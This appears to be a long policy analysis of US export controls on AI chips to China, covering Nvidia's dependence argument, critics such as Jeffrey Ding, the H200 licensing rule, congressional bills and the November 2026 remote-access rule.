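OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded less convinced that August. Asked about chip controls, he said, "My instinct is that doesn't work", and suggested that China might build its own factories or find other workarounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won't hold back China's AI ambitions*. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

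Three months later, Lehane (2026) called frontier AI a strategic asset in a letter to congressional leaders. He urged them to give the government its own ready supply of chips and data centres, which would run the models OpenAI sells, and compared this supply to the national oil reserve.

Advocates of the limits drew on analysis from several think tanks. The Special Competitive Studies Project, where Sullivan gave his 2022 speech, grew out of a federal commission led by Eric Schmidt. In 2021 that commission had recommended that the US stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Sullivan then rejected that kind of fixed lead as too small. The Institute for Progress estimated how much it would cost Chinese developers to match American supercomputers by using H200 chips, and its estimate is some of the most specific evidence against selling those chips to China.

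Just Security lists CNAS among the groups that sent the Trump administration proposals for its AI plan. CNAS's chief executive, Richard Fontaine, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company describes as an independent body that helps it pursue its public mission. Fontaine has no financial stake in Anthropic as a trustee, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust*. Still, because of this link, CNAS and Anthropic may not be fully independent of each other in supporting the controls.

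### Nvidia's dependence argument

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling American chips to China keeps it reliant on American technology and deprives its own suppliers of customers. He made the case at length in April 2026 in Patel's interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jensen Huang*. Put together with his earlier remarks, it goes like this:

1. About half the world's AI researchers are in China, and they will build on the best chips they can get.
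2. Programmers who have written software for one kind of chip seldom move to another.
3. If Chinese developers work on Nvidia's chips, their models will run best on American hardware. As those models spread abroad, so will demand for the hardware.
4. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will tune their models for Huawei's, and Huawei will get the customers and the money.
5. The US therefore leads for longer if it sells.

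Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the US if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, according to Ray Data Co's *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026). He cites telecoms equipment as a precedent, blaming American policy for driving US suppliers out of most of the world, according to notes in Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026).

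Patel pressed Huang hardest on whether users are tied to a platform. He said a model like DeepSeek's can run on any maker's chips, and that selling iPhones and Tesla cars in China had not tied the country to Apple or Tesla. Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026) reports that Huang answered that computing is different, and pointed to x86 and ARM, two processor designs that have remained dominant for decades. Huang is probably right about small developers, who depend on ready-made software for Nvidia's chips. But the largest developers can afford to write their own, and Anthropic's use of Google's and Amazon's chips is evidence that a leading developer can do most of its work without Nvidia.

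Chhabra raised a different objection to the argument, telling the Senate that Beijing will buy American chips only until it can replace them, because it wants China to be independent of foreign supplies while other countries come to depend on Chinese ones. Anthropic adds that China's big state programmes for chipmaking began years before the controls, and cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's push for self-sufficiency. If that executive is right, the sales would bring the US revenue but little lasting influence over China.

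Beijing can also order companies to buy Chinese products. Since December 2025 it has required chip factories that want approval for new capacity to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that opposes the limits. The rule could be a reaction to American controls or proof that China would never have accepted dependence on foreign suppliers. Either way, Chinese companies' buying habits matter less because the government can overrule them.

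The chips would also be useful to China as soon as they arrived. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing, one speaker said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China, and that China did not plan to make a chip as good for two years. That gap weakens Huang's argument, because the further behind Chinese chips are, the more a sale helps Chinese developers now and the less likely Huawei is to win customers abroad in the meantime.

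Anthropic accepts much of Huang's reasoning about countries other than China. It wants Washington to promote American hardware and models abroad because "locking in" American infrastructure now would deny Chinese companies a foothold. The two companies disagree about whether this can work inside China, where the government is determined to avoid being locked in. The present evidence favors Anthropic's view.

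Nvidia has a clear interest in selling to China. Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero (Fortune, 2025), and he estimates that China makes up about 40 per cent of the world's technology industry. But Nvidia also gains when American developers do well. It has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, according to a summary of Patel's interview titled *Jensen Huang*.

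### Lost revenue and market share

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made an economic case against the chip limits in spring 2025, after the Trump administration had stopped sales of the H20. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the American market alone cannot pay for developing each new generation of chips, so a ban on sales to China leaves American companies with less to spend on research. It also argues that their former customers turn to Chinese suppliers, who gain a market and the money to improve. Nvidia had already reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restriction, and analysts expected Huawei's next chip to match the H100 for 60 to 70 per cent of the price.

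ITIF supports keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military. But it considers limits on chipmaking machines a better way to hold back both Chinese AI and Chinese chipmaking, because it thinks the machines are easier to control than the chips. It therefore agrees with Anthropic about limiting equipment but disagrees with it about chips.

The argument about research spending works only if the chips that Nvidia can't sell in China go unsold. In April 2026 Huang told Patel that world demand exceeded supply. If so, other customers would buy those chips. Patel put Nvidia's revenue at about $60 billion a quarter, so the loss that ITIF cited would have been less than a tenth of one quarter's sales. Huang also said that no shortage in the supply chain lasts more than two or three years, so lost markets may hurt Nvidia more later.

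ITIF's other point, that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market, is harder to answer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts it and still wants to keep the controls. She told Fortune (2025) that their wisdom was an "open question" but that the US had already harmed itself by alerting China to the importance of chips and giving suppliers everywhere a reason to avoid American parts. Lifting the controls would not undo that. Her argument applies more to the alarm the controls caused in Beijing than to the revenue Huawei earns each year from customers who would rather buy from Nvidia.

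The Internet Governance Project rejects the idea of staying ahead by holding China back. In its 2026 critique, it argues that AI improves gradually and has no finish line, unlike the atomic bomb, which gave power to whoever built it first. It also argues that a country gains more from using a technology widely than from inventing it, and doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a war.

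Anthropic also says the competition has no finish line. Its case depends only on the weaker claim that a lead can grow, because better AI and more compute speed up the research that produces the next model. The critique offers little against that claim beyond dismissing the theory of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The group also cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls have, since 2010, cost the affected American companies $158 billion in market value, against $18 billion for the Chinese targets. The American companies' revenue fell by an average of 8.9 per cent. The estimate covers more than AI chips, and shareholders' losses are a poor guide to which country has the better AI. A government might reasonably accept heavy losses at home for a real gain in security.

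Some American chip companies want stricter rules. The Internet Governance Project, citing Reuters, says that Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips, is a driving force behind the MATCH Act. The bill would bring allies into tighter controls on chipmaking. Limits on chipmaking machines hurt the companies that make them, but they also hold back Chinese factories that could compete with Micron. The group blames special-interest lobbying for Congress's enthusiasm for such bills in general, but one company and one bill are weak evidence for that broader claim.

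William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, thinks both camps are wrong. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that advocates of strict limits assume American technology will always be better than everyone else's. But when the US restricted night-vision equipment and commercial satellites, foreign buyers found or developed alternatives. He writes that advocates of selling everywhere ignore how much will leak to China and Russia, which matters more now that the US has a capable rival. Reinsch offers no better rule for deciding what to sell, and concludes that the US should concentrate on advancing its own technology faster.

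### Jeffrey Ding's reply to Anthropic

The most detailed criticism of the 2028 paper came from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies change the balance of power. He published it two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI, under the title *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

Ding first questions Anthropic's date for transformative AI. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic later wrote about 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017, and says people in the field have told him ever since that such AI is two years away. His complaint about these predictions is fair, but Anthropic moved its date less than he suggests, since it wrote that it expected transformative AI by 2028, which could still mean 2027.

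The date matters because the benefits and drawbacks of the limits arrive at different times. If AI transforms national power within two years, a temporary lead could be very valuable, and China would have little time to build its own chip industry. If the change takes ten years or more, China has time to replace American suppliers and move its supply chains out of reach of future controls, which makes the arguments of Huang and ITIF much stronger. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* makes the same connection and supports the looser policy, arguing that AI progress had levelled off.

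In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that within four years AI went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Ding's main objection is that militaries will be slow to put AI to use, even if the technology improves quickly. Anthropic had written that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that the more than ten general-purpose technologies he has studied, such as electricity, were adopted slowly. Armies took decades to make full use of electric power, and gained most from it in communications, transport and logistics rather than in dramatic new weapons. He expects the same of AI, because organisations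 have to change how they work. For example, a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a time fixing problems the AI had introduced.

A reader replied under the article that Ding had not taken seriously the chance that AI would improve massively and quickly, including by improving itself. This is the best objection to his use of history. A sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work needed to adopt it, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory or train its workers. Ding does raise this possibility, and cites the OpenAI team as evidence that people would still have a lot to rearrange. But the example also supports his critics, since three people built a working product that way.

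OpenAI's own submissions support Ding's argument. Lehane told the White House that federal agencies' use of AI was "unacceptably low", and that security approval for a new tool took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in business. In his 2026 letter, he warned that models improve within months, while the government takes much longer to install the compute to run them.

The best evidence for rapid adoption comes from hacking. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic had caught a group using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, and that Anthropic believed the group was working for the Chinese state. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Hackers can adopt a new model almost at once because they need no new factories, vehicles or training schools. An army that wants AI in its logistics or weapons faces more of the delays that Ding describes.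 The case gives only limited support to chip controls, because the hackers used an American model over the internet. It better supports Anthropic's wish to restrict access to models.

Ding's third objection is that Anthropic offers only two futures. The second combines three things that need not occur together: Chinese models nearly as good as the best, rapid adoption in China, and success in world markets. Ding argues that China is slow to adopt new technology. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong domestic suppliers. He also doubts that countries will divide neatly into users of American and Chinese AI, since the American start-up Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model. And he thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world, comparing that reasoning to the old hope that the internet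 would spread democracy.

Anthropic presents the scenarios as illustrations, and it treats technical ability, adoption at home and sales abroad as separate contests. But it gives no probability for either scenario or for anything in between. A legislator can't tell from the paper whether closing one loophole would extend the American lead by a month or a year, or how much an eight-month lead would be worth.

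### How far the companies' interests matter

Both sides have tried to discredit each other by pointing to financial interests. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, writes that Huang kept repeating himself because his pay depended on not hearing the other side. Ding suggests that few experts criticised the 2028 paper because many of them work for Anthropic or hope to.

These are good reasons to check the companies' claims, but they don't make the claims false. Whether China can replace the H200 within two years depends on Chinese factories, regardless of who raises the question. The companies' interests also conflict, so a reader who rejected every argument that suited its author would have to reject the cases both for and against selling.

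Chhabra had already argued for the largest possible lead in 2022, when he worked for the government. His later salary from Anthropic can't explain why he reached that view, though it may affect how hard he presses it and which remedies he prefers.

A company's interests matter more when outsiders have to take its word. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract answers from its models, according to Just Security. The company holds the account records and wants a law against the practice. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies "bounded distrust" to Huang, whom he considers an unreliable narrator with a product to sell. Anthropic's figures deserve the same caution. By the same logic, remarks that go against a speaker's interests deserve more weight, such as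 Altman's doubts about the controls his company had asked Washington to extend, or Huang's admission that he could not make enough chips to meet demand.

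## Why did the Trump administration sell chips to China and then tighten the rules again?

The second Trump administration inherited a policy of seeking the largest possible lead over China and at first tightened it. Within months it was approving chip sales instead, arguing that they would weaken Chinese chipmakers. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again, this time for Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

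### The H20, restricted and then released

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell China Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, chips designed to stay within the existing limits. Nvidia told investors that the government feared the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a risk BIS had also cited in 2022. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on inventory and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion.

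The government had described the requirement as indefinite, but in July it assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) quotes Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who told Fox News that if China doesn't buy American chips, it will make its own. Chinese chipmakers could then "jump ahead", he said, because they would have their home market to themselves. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Neither reason addressed the supercomputer risk, which had not changed since April.

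In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. The payment did nothing for security, since it didn't make the chips any less useful to Chinese laboratories. It worked slightly against Hassett's argument, because if Nvidia passed any of the charge on to buyers, Huawei's chips would look cheaper. It also raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

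Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, told Semafor that the H20 was essential for training and running frontier models and that China could not yet make such chips at scale. Todd Young, a Republican senator, thought both sides had a good case. He wanted technical limits that officials would revise over time, so that the government did not have to argue over every chip.

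### From the largest lead to dependence

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 has about six times the performance of the H20. According to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), Trump said the sales would help American firms stay ahead of Chinese chipmakers by reducing demand for Chinese chips.

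This is the dependence argument that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had been making. Hassett and Trump were talking about the lead of American chipmakers over Chinese ones. By that measure, a sale to Alibaba is a gain because Huawei loses the order, even though Alibaba can then train better models. By contrast, when Jake Sullivan called in 2022 for the largest possible lead, he wanted to keep advanced computing power away from China, so every good chip China obtained was a loss.

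Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration also argued that the chips it was selling were generations behind the latest technology. This argument resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected, and it overstates the gap for the H200, which was one generation behind.

Sullivan, who had left government, objected that China's main problem was a shortage of advanced computing power and that Trump was solving that problem for China. Media reports had said that Trump acted partly because Huawei's chips were improving, but John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, disputed that basis for the decision. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he replied in a letter that Huawei owed those gains to a chip it had obtained illegally, through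 shell companies, from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. In the letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) says that Huawei's next chip, the 910D, was a step backward because Chinese factories could not match the earlier chip at scale.

If Moolenaar was right, the dependence argument fits the H20 much better than the H200. By January 2026 Chinese companies had chips that rivalled the H20, so each H20 that Nvidia sold probably replaced a Chinese chip. No Chinese chip came close to the H200, so sales of the H200 didn't replace Chinese chips.

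The Brookings essay in favour of loosening the controls gives a better defence of the decision, which is that Chinese customers may be worth more to the US than a temporary lead if superintelligence is far off. AI's rapid progress in 2026 has weakened the premise that superintelligence is far off.

### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law. It took effect on 15 January and opened case-by-case review to AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. Its limits on processing and memory speed seem to have been set to fit AMD's chip. AMD lists the MI325X's dense 16-bit speed as about 1,307 trillion operations per second, which makes its total processing performance (TPP) about 20,900, just below the limit of 21,000.

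To qualify for case-by-case review, a seller has to certify that:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule;
- the exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American customers;
- shipments to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred organisations can't use the chips remotely;
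- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.

The seller must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Rules against sales to military users still apply.

The 50 percent limit appears to count everything a seller has shipped to American customers, including in earlier years. If so, it is loosest for a chip late in its life, when Americans have already made most of their purchases.

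BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. It did not repeat Trump's argument about demand for Chinese chips. This standard was weaker than what officials had wanted in 2022, which was to keep the gap as wide as possible, because China could narrow the gap considerably without violating it.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States to buyers inside China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from other countries or to Chinese companies' sites abroad. On paper, Tencent could therefore get an H200 more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

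Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect its fee, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports but not duties on imports. That week Trump signed a proclamation placing a 25 per cent duty on advanced chips made abroad that pass through the country, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so chips bound for China now had to enter the US, where Nvidia paid the duty and a laboratory could test them.

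### Beijing limits the purchases

Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s, but the Chinese government was slow to let them in. In January 2026 customs officials told shipping agents that the chip was not permitted, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. Later that month, while Huang was visiting China, Beijing allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 in total. It also discussed making importers buy a quota of Chinese chips.

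The approval did not produce sales. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports. By May the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but most held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* gives two likely reasons: Beijing wanted to support Chinese chipmakers, and it worried that someone might tamper with the chips while they were in the United States. The chips had to pass through the country so that Washington could collect its 25 per cent.

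In July, Beijing began to allow limited purchases of Nvidia H200 chips. Companies had to state how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That would be less than half the number Beijing had approved in January.

This record supports the objection that Beijing can overrule Chinese companies' choice of supplier. Beijing let in enough chips to relieve a shortage and kept most of the market for Huawei and other domestic firms. Because of Beijing's limits, China received far less computing power than Washington was willing to sell it, which gave the advocates of a large American lead something they wanted.

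### 879,868 approvals and few known deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) gives the exact total as 879,868, about a quarter of the number requested.

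Four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, gives their approved quantities:

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share astonishing and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department replied that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants.

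Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself make a company a military user under export law, so the approvals may have been lawful. They are still hard to reconcile with the reasons BIS gave in 2022 and 2023, when it said exporters could no longer tell which Chinese sales were purely civilian. In January 2026 a defender of the new rule had assured a House hearing that officials would approve no chips for a military end user, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). That assurance depends on telling civilian sales from military ones, which BIS had said exporters could no longer do.

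The figures are for approvals, although McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China". The released documents mark the orders Mathur lists, including those for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, as not shipped. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told the committee there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November Reuters was reporting that several large internet companies had each received about that many.

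The known deliveries therefore come to a few tens of thousands of chips. If five companies had each received 10,000, the total would be under 6 per cent of the number approved. There is no public figure for AMD's deliveries, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Even the chips that Chinese companies did buy may not all have gone to China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. This seems to conflict with the January rule, which still presumed that licenses for Chinese companies' foreign sites would be denied.

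### Congress pushes back

Members of both parties opposed the sales. In December 2025, Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks asked the Commerce Department to disclose each H200 licence within 48 hours of approving it. Meeks later called the January rule a strategic mistake and pointed out that the Justice Department had just broken up a network accused of smuggling or trying to smuggle $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China.

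Three bills would take some of the decisions away from the administration:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act**, Mast's bill, would make the administration notify Congress before it allows AI chip exports to China and other adversaries, and let Congress block them, much as it can with arms sales. It would also ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. In June Mast submitted a chip licensing amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026), which decides which amendments the full House may vote on.
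- **The GAIN AI Act** would make chipmakers serve American customers before they sell to China. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. The January rule's conditions on American supply do some of the same work, though BIS can change them without a vote.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require sellers to verify where their advanced chips are and to report any that go astray. Nvidia opposes it, although the company has built software that can show which country a chip is operating in and offers it to customers as an option.

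Reuters reported on 26 November that the Chip Security Act was among several export control bills with new momentum, and that Congress might add it to the defence bill it expected to pass in December. Any bill this Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Congress has had more success in increasing funding for BIS, which is sending more officers abroad to check on chips. Eight officers covered the whole world in 2025. BIS expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint.

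### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

The new momentum in Congress came from a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive around 12 November 2026, after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, an alleged Chinese spy and former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. American authorities had spent more than two years investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. Lutnick faced criticism for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

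BIS listed Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries in the last week of November. The listing may have little practical effect on Megaspeed, since Nvidia says it cut off sales to the company in June 2025.

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang after 11 days, with Trump's help. He disputes that Alice Huang is a Chinese asset. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's December 2026 report *Jensen Huang hearing*.

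The affair matters more for enforcement than for the dependence argument. It does not weaken that argument, which depends on how Chinese buyers and the Chinese government behave. Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang accepted that smuggling was happening (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). The January rule depends heavily on what sellers know and certify about their customers, so the dominant seller's long denial is a reason to check those certifications.

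### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned. Work on it must have begun before the scandal, because the text runs to 132 pages and lawyers had long been waiting for it. The scandal may have helped settle an argument inside the government. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it.

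BIS said the rule would stop Chinese companies from getting around existing limits by using data centres in third countries. By then they were renting about a quarter of their computing power from such data centres. The rented chips could be better than any the US would license for sale to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which US law bars from China.

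A government could consistently sell older chips on strict terms while restricting the rental of newer ones, but the aim of keeping China reliant on American technology doesn't explain the rental limits. Renting would serve that aim better than selling. A Chinese engineer who rents an Nvidia chip in Malaysia writes software for Nvidia's system just as one using a purchased chip in Shanghai would, and Washington can end a rental at any time but can't take back a chip that has been sold. The November rule makes more sense as a return to protecting the American lead in AI.

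The main provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send them advanced chips if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips those companies can use. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold works out as:

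12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Press reports round this to 750. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a company order without a licence. It is also odd given the January policy, under which ByteDance lawfully received about 10,000 H200s. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so ByteDance received about 13 times as much computing power as it could rent from one foreign data centre without a licence.

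Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between buildings, because BIS adds together linked data centres that share resources. They can't avoid it by using a middleman either. Holland & Knight explains that the work still counts if a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

The rule gives data centres new duties. According to the National Law Review, it can cover chips already installed in a data centre if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Suppliers must obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. American operators get no exemption for their foreign sites.

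Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule took effect on 19 November, so the deadline falls on 17 February 2027. Those that miss it could face fines, criminal charges or a place on the Entity List.

The exemption for recommender systems covers only those that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content and do nothing else, including generating anything new. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance and Alibaba both run recommendation software and train large AI models, so a data centre that serves them would have to keep the two kinds of work separate and be able to prove it.

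Under a separate provision, advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use. BIS sees a higher risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS added a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

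### Early compliance and criticism

Some companies reacted within days. On 20 November the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai-based data-centre operator that provides infrastructure to Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal announced four days earlier. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its clients by mid-2027. Some operators had already written contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if US rules changed. Mint expects many of the freed chips to go to American companies, which are struggling to build enough data centres at home. If so, the rule will increase American computing power as well as reduce China's.

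Lawyers have questioned whether BIS had the authority to do this, because it had earlier advised that export rules did not cover rented computing. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have explicitly granted that authority. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale points out that BIS went ahead without it. A data centre operator challenging the rule in court could cite that lobbying as evidence that BIS lacked the authority.

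The other main complaint is that BIS has reinterpreted an old rule retroactively. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says that this requirement always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies to report their own past violations. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this reading, since the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing and companies had built an industry on the belief that renting was legal. That belief was reasonable, given the agency's earlier advice.

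The rule could also increase smuggling. An operator with only Chinese customers may not be able to replace them by February, and people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some smaller operators might find it more profitable to disappear and ship their chips to China. In December 2025 an American officer checking a company's Nvidia servers at a warehouse in South-East Asia found dummies with labels peeled from the real machines. According to an indictment, the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The US had only one export control officer for the region at the time, and is now adding others in Malaysia and Thailand.

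## How did the limits spread from chips to AI models?

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended export controls from the chips that train AI models to the models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and created the first control on model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it. American developers did more than the rule did to keep their models from Chinese users, by refusing to serve them, and then complained that Chinese companies were still gaining access and copying the models' capabilities.

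### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could keep buying the best chips without a licence if the buyers certified they would follow certain conditions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the existing near-ban. The rest of the world, including 17 members of the European Union, faced restrictions between these two levels.

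A company in the middle group could receive chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year without a licence, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s. Larger orders counted against an allowance for the whole country, which was 790 million TPP for the three years to the end of 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

BIS could double the allowance for a government that promised to protect the chips. A data-centre company that passed a security review got a separate allowance in each country, which rose from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

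BIS set the company allowances roughly 12 months, or one generation, behind the size of cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. Jake Sullivan had rejected this kind of fixed gap for China in 2022, but the rule applied it to countries such as Poland and Portugal. The rule also required American companies with a worldwide authorisation to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. These requirements applied however secure the foreign site was, so they make more sense as a way to keep the largest clusters at home and in close allies than as a precaution against smuggling.

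### The control on model weights

BIS gave the weights of advanced models their own classification number, ECCN 4E091. It covered closed models, those with unpublished weights, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. BIS used the number of operations as a stand-in for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In training it might average 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. For a cluster of 10,000:

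10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days

A company with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to train such a model. A middle-group country that put its whole allowance into one cluster would need about 58, so the chip caps alone would not have prevented it from training one. BIS expected the leading developers to be training on many times more operations by the end of the decade, and was counting on that growth.

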